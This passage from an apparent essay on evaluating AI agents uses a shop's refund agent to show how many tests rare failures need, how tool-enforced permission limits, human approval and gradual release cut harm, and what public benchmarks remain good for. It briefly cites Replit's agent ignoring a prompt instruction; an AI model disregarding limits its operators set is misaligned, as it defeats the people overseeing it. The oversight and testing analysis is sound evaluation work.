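Suppose the shop's agent gets through all 300 test cases without a severe failure, which the shop defines as a wrong refund above $200. By the 3/n rule, the true rate of severe failures could still be as high as about 1%. At 10,000 requests a month, that would be about 100 severe failures, though the real number may be zero.

More tests lower the limit slowly. The table assumes that reviewing a case takes five minutes.

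| Cases without a severe failure | Highest rate still plausible | Severe failures a month | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 | 83 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 250 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 | 2,500 |

The shop's certificate allows one severe failure in 10,000 requests, so the shop would need 30,000 cases with no severe failure. The shop takes three months to receive that many requests, and one reviewer would take more than a year to check them.

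Limiting an agent's permissions can make the same amount of testing much more informative. Suppose the payment tool blocks any refund larger than what the customer paid for the item. A wrong refund above $200 is then possible only on items that cost more than $200, which account for 500 of the shop's 10,000 monthly requests. A random sample of 300 requests includes only about 15 of these, and 15 tests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 18%, or 90 severe failures a month. If the shop instead tests 300 requests about these expensive items and finds no failure, the upper bound falls to 1% of the 500 requests, or five severe failures a month.

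To cut wrong refunds from five a month to one, the shop could have an employee approve every refund above $200. At three minutes each, 500 approvals a month would take 25 hours. If the agent drafts five wrong refunds and the employee catches four, one gets through, which is what the certificate allows. The shop should also measure what share of wrong drafts the employee catches, because someone who approves hundreds of correct drafts may stop reading them closely. It could add a few deliberately wrong drafts to the queue and count how many the employee rejects.

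The payment tool has to enforce both limits. An instruction in the prompt is much weaker, because an agent can ignore it, as Replit's agent did.

A gradual release limits the harm in a different way. If the true rate of severe failures is 1%, an agent that handles 500 requests a month will cause about five, instead of the 100 a month it would cause after a full release. It is about 99% likely to cause at least one in the first month, so a careful review would probably expose the problem. If the true rate is 0.1%, the chance of a first month with no severe failures is about 61%. After such a month, the shop could release the agent fully and get about ten severe failures a month.

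### Whether local tests are worth the trouble

The most obvious objection is the work required. Pan and colleagues describe two teams that needed months to collect and label data because their fields had no usable public data. A supplier could in principle build one test for many customers, but a company that makes voice agents found this infeasible because each client had its own tools and local ways of speaking.

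A small firm has less money for tests, but it also faces fewer failures. If 1% of requests end in a severe failure, a shop with 300 requests a month has three such failures, compared with 100 at a firm with 10,000 requests. The shop could begin by testing the agent on 50 past cases and letting it only draft replies. Fifty cases without an error would not justify letting the agent send refunds alone, but a test of that size would expose an agent that gets one case in ten wrong, and an employee would still read every draft. If even this is too much work, the firm has no good grounds for giving the agent more freedom, whatever the agent's public benchmark score.

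Local tests can also contain the same grading errors as public ones. Hundreds of outsiders may examine a popular benchmark, while only two people may check the shop's answer key. If reviewers notice only 80% of severe failures, 300 apparently clean cases are still consistent with a true rate of 1.25%, or 125 failures a month. Some mistakes take a long time to appear. One team in the production study builds agents that help clinicians get insurance approval, and it learns of errors only when they cause financial losses or delays for patients.

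The people who run the test may also want the agent to pass. Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers can optimise for a reliability score without fixing the underlying problem, and that a company could use a good score to justify releasing an agent too early. NIST recommends involving assessors who did not build the system, which helps guard against this bias. In a small firm, the assessor could be an employee who will have to deal with the agent's mistakes.

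These objections are good reasons to keep claims modest, but most of them apply at least as strongly to a public score. A benchmark with 115 retail tasks is also too small to detect rare failures, and its answer key had errors for years. A local test at least has the right rules, tools and customers. The objection about rare failures is harder to answer, because most organisations can't afford enough tests to settle it. They have to make the worst failures impossible or easy to reverse, and keep monitoring the agent after release.

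### What public benchmarks remain good for

Public benchmarks are most useful before a local evaluation begins. NIST suggests that automated benchmarks may be particularly helpful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. The shop can shorten its list of candidates by dropping those that do badly on several benchmarks resembling its work. Here a low score is often more informative than a high one. An agent that keeps issuing wrong refunds in τ-bench, where the records are tidy, is unlikely to do better with messy records and impatient customers, unless the low score came from faulty tasks or a poor scaffold.

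They are also useful for spotting regressions, where something that worked before an update stops working. Pan and colleagues report that a newer model can break an agent's workflow, and that one team kept older models running for this reason. If an agent passed 113 of τ²-bench's 114 telecom tasks last week and passes 95 after an update, something has probably gone wrong with the way it calls tools or follows instructions. Even though the shop doesn't sell phone contracts, it can investigate the drop before any customer is affected. A benchmark that leading agents have almost solved works well for this, because a sudden drop stands out. An unchanged score doesn't rule out a problem, since the update may have changed how the agent handles a rule that only the shop has.
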